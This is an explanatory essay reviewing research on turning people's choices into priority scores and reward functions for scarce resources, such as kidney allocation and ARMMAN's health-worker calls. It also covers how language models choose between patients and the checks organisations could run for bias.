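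In one divisive comparison, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, but individuals gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. The near-tie therefore came mostly from people with opposite preferences, and only partly from indecision. With 52 people, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points, so another sample could easily have favoured patient B. An algorithm that follows the order of the pooled priority scores would still pick patient A whenever the two were tied.

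Rushing doesn't seem to explain the changes. On that comparison, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds otherwise. People changed their answers more often when their own choices in other comparisons implied similar scores for the two patients. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, so some of the instability is probably noise in close decisions.

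Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The researchers then trained a separate model on each person's choices and tested it on choices held back from training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities had both shifted a lot than for the most stable people.

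Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict a random change of answer. But for the least stable group, the error rate also tended to grow as people made more choices after the model was trained, clearly so in three of four tests. Random answers alone wouldn't cause this, so some of these people's priorities had probably drifted.

Even the stable participants relied on fewer attributes in later sessions. They may have become tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make their early choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

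### Reasoning that a score can't represent

In the earlier interviews, which did ask for reasons, 10 of the 20 interviewees used a threshold or some other rule that an ordinary weighted sum can't represent. For some, having a dependent counted in a patient's favour, but a second dependent made no further difference. Others considered time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

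The importance of one attribute could also depend on another. Two people thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Four people changed their opinions as they talked. One first dismissed a patient's future working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients.

A more flexible score can handle some of this. Freedman and colleagues estimated a separate score for each of their eight profiles, so the scores didn't have to be weighted sums. That becomes impractical with more detailed profiles, since even four attributes with three values each produce 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs. Given enough choices, a neural network could learn thresholds from a sample of those pairs.

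But no score for individual patients can represent some of the rules that people described. One interviewee looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

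A and B would gain a similar number of years, so this person chooses B, who has a dependent. B and C would also gain a similar number, so the person chooses C, who has more dependents. But A would gain eight years more than C, so the person chooses A over C. No set of scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these three choices would give all three patients the same score, as if the person had no preference, although every choice followed a clear rule.

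## Reward functions and language models that allocate scarce resources

The kidney survey shows that developers can turn people's choices into priority scores for patients. The argument that raters' biases could then decide who gets a scarce resource has four premises:

1. Raters' choices favour some kinds of people for reasons that shouldn't count.
2. A reward fitted to those choices keeps the preference.
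3. An organisation uses that reward to rank people.
4. Nothing after the ranking corrects it.

All four have to be true for the harm to occur, and the evidence for them is uneven.

People's choices clearly depend on whom they are judging, but it's less clear how often their reasons are improper. The kidney survey couldn't separate stigma against heavy drinkers from other reasons for passing them over. Sap and colleagues found that racist beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts much better than ratings of harmless posts in dialect.

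The claim that the reward keeps the preference has better support. The algebra implies it under ideal conditions, and Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found something similar in practice in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between two kidney patients differing in age, drinking and number of dependents. They trained four open language models on 30 choices from each person and tested them on the other ten. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. Before this training, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and afterwards about as often. The models had therefore learned the human penalty for drinking, whether or not it was justified. However, these models output a choice instead of a score, and the test doesn't show how well they would predict the choices of anyone outside the 132.

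An ordinary reward model ranks responses, so even one biased by race or gender doesn't put one person ahead of another in a queue. Doing that requires a system built to rank people, like the one Freedman and colleagues built for allocating kidneys. *DOPL* (2024) defines a more general planning problem, in which the planner receives no numerical reward, only which of two recipients is preferred. The comparisons cover only people the planner has just helped, so anyone it never picks would never be compared.

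The closest working system to a language model that allocates scarce resources is an algorithm that ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, uses to choose which mothers get a phone call from a health worker. The algorithm doesn't learn its reward from raters. According to Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, the algorithm's reward is fixed and counts every mother equally.

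Whether anything corrects a biased ranking depends on the organisation. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm limited the harm by using the scores only to break ties. Staff could also review and overrule a ranking, but a reviewer who shared the raters' prejudice might see nothing wrong with it.

### How scarcity changes the effect of a bias

A made-up example shows how a modest bias in scores affects who gets help. Suppose two groups of 500 people apply, and need follows the same bell curve in both. The score measures need perfectly, except that it adds 0.3 standard deviations to everyone in one group. The places go to the highest scorers. The figures are averages calculated from these assumptions.

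| Places available | Favoured group | Other group | Favoured group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 280 | 220 | 56% |
| 100 | 63 | 37 | 63% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 69% |

The bias is the same in every row, but its effect on the shares grows as places become scarcer. With 100 places, people in the favoured group get in if their need is at least 1.15 standard deviations above average, while the others have to reach 1.45. About 12.6% of the favoured group and 7.4% of the other group meet these thresholds, a ratio of 1.7. With ten places, the thresholds rise to about 2.2 and 2.5 standard deviations. The same difference of 0.3 now gives a ratio of 2.2, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster further from the average.

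When places are scarcer, the odds are more unequal, but fewer people lose a place because of the bias. The disfavoured group loses 30 places out of 500, 13 out of 100 and about two out of ten.

### Choosing whom to call each week

ARMMAN's problem is a little different because it allocates help repeatedly. It sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and there are too few health workers to phone them all. In a typical simulation of the programme, workers can call 210 of 2,100 women each week, the same proportion as 100 places for 1,000 applicants.

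Researchers model this as a restless bandit. A bandit is a problem of choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. Each woman is one option, and she is either engaged with the messages or not. The bandit is "restless" because women can start or stop listening even if nobody calls them. For each woman, the planner estimates the chance of each change with and without a call. It then calculates the Whittle index, which is roughly how much extra reward a call this week would bring, including its effect on later weeks. The women with the highest indices get the calls.

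The index doesn't measure need. A woman who would keep listening anyway has a low index, and so does a woman who wouldn't respond to a call. But the reward can change the order. By default, each week of engagement earns one point for any woman. One of the rewards that Behari and colleagues use to represent a priority for older women is

$$R = 0.1s + 2s \times [\text{oldest age group}]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the woman is engaged and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is 1 for women in the oldest age group and 0 for everyone else. An engaged woman in that group earns 2.1 points, while any other engaged woman earns 0.1. The Whittle index grows in proportion to these points. A younger woman would therefore be called ahead of an older one only if the call would do more than 21 times as much for her engagement. The formula contains no penalty for younger women, but they bear most of the cost.

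Behari and colleagues wanted health workers to be able to set such priorities in plain language. They had Gemini Pro, a Google language model, turn 16 requests into reward functions, simulate the results and revise its work. Its rewards averaged 0.93 and the default reward 0.57, on a scale where random calls score 0 and a human-written reward scores 1. The test was a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers, and ARMMAN didn't use the rewards in its programme.

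Some requests were ambiguous, such as one about "technically challenged" mothers. The human-written reward for that request favoured women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. One of Gemini's attempts also favoured women who were illiterate or took calls in the evening. A reward function can therefore contain a wrong assumption about people even if no rater made a biased choice.

### Side effects of a priority

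Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that even a clear request could have effects it didn't mention. They asked for a reward that would prioritise low-income women, using Behari and colleagues' method and ARMMAN's data. Low-income women spent more weeks engaged in the simulation, but highly educated women spent fewer. The number of calls is fixed, so extra calls to some women have to come from others, and income and education are related. (The researchers report engagement here, not how many calls each group received.)

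A health worker might accept this trade if she knew about it. The request gave her no way of knowing.

In their remedy, the language model writes 20 candidate reward functions, and a separate program, which they call an adjudicator, picks one. The adjudicator simulates each candidate, scores it on every goal, and combines the scores by a rule that the user selects. That rule can determine which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate raises engagement by 20% among low-income women and 2% among older women, while another raises it by 9% in both groups. The first wins if the rule is to add up the gains, but the second wins if the rule is based on the worst-off group.

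The user can also add a goal of limiting effects on other groups, such as keeping engagement at each education level close to its default. The researchers compared adding this goal with simply asking the language model to avoid side effects. In the table, the unintended shift measures how far engagement moved between groups not named in the request.

| Who picks the reward | Goals | Summed change for prioritised groups | Unintended shift |
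|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Priorities only | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Priorities and no side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator | Priorities only | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator | Priorities and no side effects | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects hardly reduced them, and it eliminated the benefit to the groups that were supposed to gain. The adjudicator cut the shift by about two-thirds. The difference between 13.1% and 15.4% for the prioritised groups is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the extra goal also helped them.

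These results also depend in part on responses that Verma and colleagues generated artificially, because real calls were too rare to show how each woman would respond to one. The adjudicator can protect only groups identified in the data. The experiment used income, education and age, so a shift between speakers of different languages would have gone unnoticed.

### Training on unreliable preferences

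Neither of these methods learns from preference pairs, but Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) used them in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. They trained a small language model, Phi-3 Mini, to write reward functions for the same programme, using direct preference optimization on 9,500 pairs of candidate rewards. Human labels would have been expensive, so they had GPT‑4o mini judge each pair ten times, which gave an estimate of how often it preferred each candidate.

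The researchers expected these labels to be unreliable because it's hard to judge a reward function without working out whom it would help, and a request such as "prioritize older individuals" doesn't specify an age. Their method therefore assumes that the true choice rate could be anywhere within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of the observed rate $q$, and trains the model to do as well as possible in the worst case. The setting $\rho$ controls how cautious the method is. With $\rho$ at 0.1, an observed rate of 60% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

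Would this remove a bias that all the labels share? Kim and colleagues don't test that, but the formula gives a partial answer. If the range includes 50%, the safest thing to learn is no preference at all. With $\rho$ at 0.1, this happens for any observed rate between about 35% and 65%. The method would therefore erase a weak bias, along with every correct preference that was equally weak. A stronger bias would survive in reduced form, with an observed rate of 80% learned as 67%. (This assumes that the model can fit each pair separately.)

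Kim and colleagues did test random noise by mixing in reversed preferences, which pulls choice rates towards 50% but doesn't favour any group. Measured by human-designed rewards, the method with $\rho$ at 0.1 scored 3.9% higher than ordinary training when both used the original labels, and 1.8% higher when both used the noisier ones. Both methods did better with the added noise, possibly because it kept the model from learning accidental patterns in labels that were already poor.

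One of their examples shows such a pattern. The request was to prefer "both young and elderly beneficiaries". After ordinary training on noisy labels, the model wrote a reward that also gave extra weight to women with little education and women with low incomes. The cautious version dropped income but kept education:

$$R = s + 3s \times [\text{young or old}] + 2s \times [\text{little education}]$$

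A middle-aged woman with little education therefore counts three times as much as one with more. Many health workers might approve of that priority, but the request mentioned only age. The paper shows only two examples, so we can't tell how often this happens.

### Language models choosing between patients

An organisation could also ask a language model whom to help instead of using a reward function. Dickerson and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT‑4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, to choose which patients should get a kidney. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones. In one test, each model compared the eight kinds of patient from Freedman and colleagues' survey, and made the comparisons 30 times.

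Every model agreed with people about the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked profiles, but they disagreed about the middle. People slightly favoured a healthy 30-year-old who drank frequently over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, but many models treated drinking as the most important factor and reversed that order. Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who rarely drank, whatever the patients' ages and health. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. If an exchange used these rankings to break ties, the older patient would win every simple tie with the younger drinker under Llama's ranking and lose every one under DeepSeek's.

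When two patients differed only in how many people depended on them, most people chose the one with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. In comparisons that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to divide opinion, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to obesity and time on the waiting list.

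The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 comparisons, people chose against the majority 17% of the time, and the models between 0.2% and 6%. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, people often took it, but the models rarely did. A hospital that followed such a model would apply a nearly fixed rule to a question that divides the public. Training on people's choices made the models choose the coin flip more often, but mostly in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

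Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, got almost the opposite result about randomness. They tested 12 newer models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning. The model could give a kidney to either of two patients or leave the decision to chance. One patient had no history of harmful behaviour, while the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped.

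| | Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models nearly always chose to decide at random. In a related set of scenarios, models and people gave almost identical ratings of a patient's responsibility for harmful behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5), but the models rated basing the decision on that behaviour as more unfair (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always passed over the patient with the harmful history, while GPT‑5.4 mini chose that patient about 20% of the time.

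What the patient had known also affected the models' choices more than people's. Models without extended reasoning favoured the other patient 37.4% of the time if the patient had understood the risks, but only 12.6% if the patient had had no easy way to learn about them. People's choices barely changed between the two cases.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the wording explained the difference from the earlier kidney study, but models still chose chance when the option was called flipping a coin. They attribute the difference to the scenario. Their two patients were otherwise identical, and the description ruled out any medical effect of the behaviour, so a model that disregarded blame had no reason to prefer either patient. The newer models may also behave differently. Either way, a developer who ran only one of these tests would get a misleading idea of how often language models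 leave such decisions to chance.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of decisions in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, giving 11 models 208 rare-disease cases, each with two defensible actions that served different ethical values. Every model chose justice more consistently than any other value, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. Most of these choices favoured equal distribution over prioritising the patients in greatest need. Equality here often meant refusing a very expensive treatment that would use too much of a shared budget, which differs from giving two patients equal chances.

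The models' choices were also strongly associated with who made the decision. For three GPT models, the odds of choosing the action that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. But the researchers didn't vary the decision-maker within a case. Committees mostly appeared in cases about shared resources, so the content of the cases could explain much of the association. The study also had no human comparison group.

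None of these tests shows that raters caused the models' preferences. Hosseini and colleagues think training on human feedback plausibly reinforces a preference for equal chances, because it penalises answers that look discriminatory. They doubt this is the whole explanation, since the models call the alternative unfair and randomise at least as often when they reason for longer. But the same training could have taught the models both the choice and the justification.

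The gap between models and people doesn't rule out the raters' influence either, because raters judge a chatbot's answers, while survey participants choose between patients. Someone who would pass over a former heavy drinker in a survey might still mark down a chatbot that recommended doing so. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would be a first step towards finding out whether raters influenced its choices.

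### Checks an organisation could run

Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts monitor how a proposed reward affects each group and step in if necessary. An organisation could start before it gives anything out by applying the score to past applicants and comparing the winners with those a lottery or equal weights would choose. The comparison should include groups not named in the priority, since they can be affected too, as educated women were. It should also use the real number of places, because a bias that looks minor when half the applicants succeed can matter much more when one in a hundred does.

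Unequal shares don't prove bias, because one group may need more help. To account for this, the organisation must measure need using a source other than the raters, such as medical records. It could also change one attribute of each applicant, such as gender, and count how many cross the cut-off. This count is more informative than the average change in score, because whether a change affects the decision depends on how close the applicant was to the cut-off.

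The organisation could check whether the raters are responsible by refitting the score several times, leaving out a different group of raters each time. If the ranking of two kinds of applicant changes depending on which group is left out, someone has to decide whose choices should count. The organisation could test a language model by swapping the order of the patients, adding or removing the option of a random choice, and naming a different decision-maker in the same case.

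Monitoring the results afterwards also helps, but it works worst where places are scarcest. In the example with equal need, an unbiased score would produce a split as uneven as 63 to 37 only about 1% of the time, so one round would raise suspicion. With ten places, it would produce a split of 7 to 3 or worse about a third of the time. A combined split of 21 to 9 over three rounds would be fairly convincing, since one that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. An organisation with ten places a year would therefore need about three years of results to notice a bias that it could have found by testing the score on past applicants.
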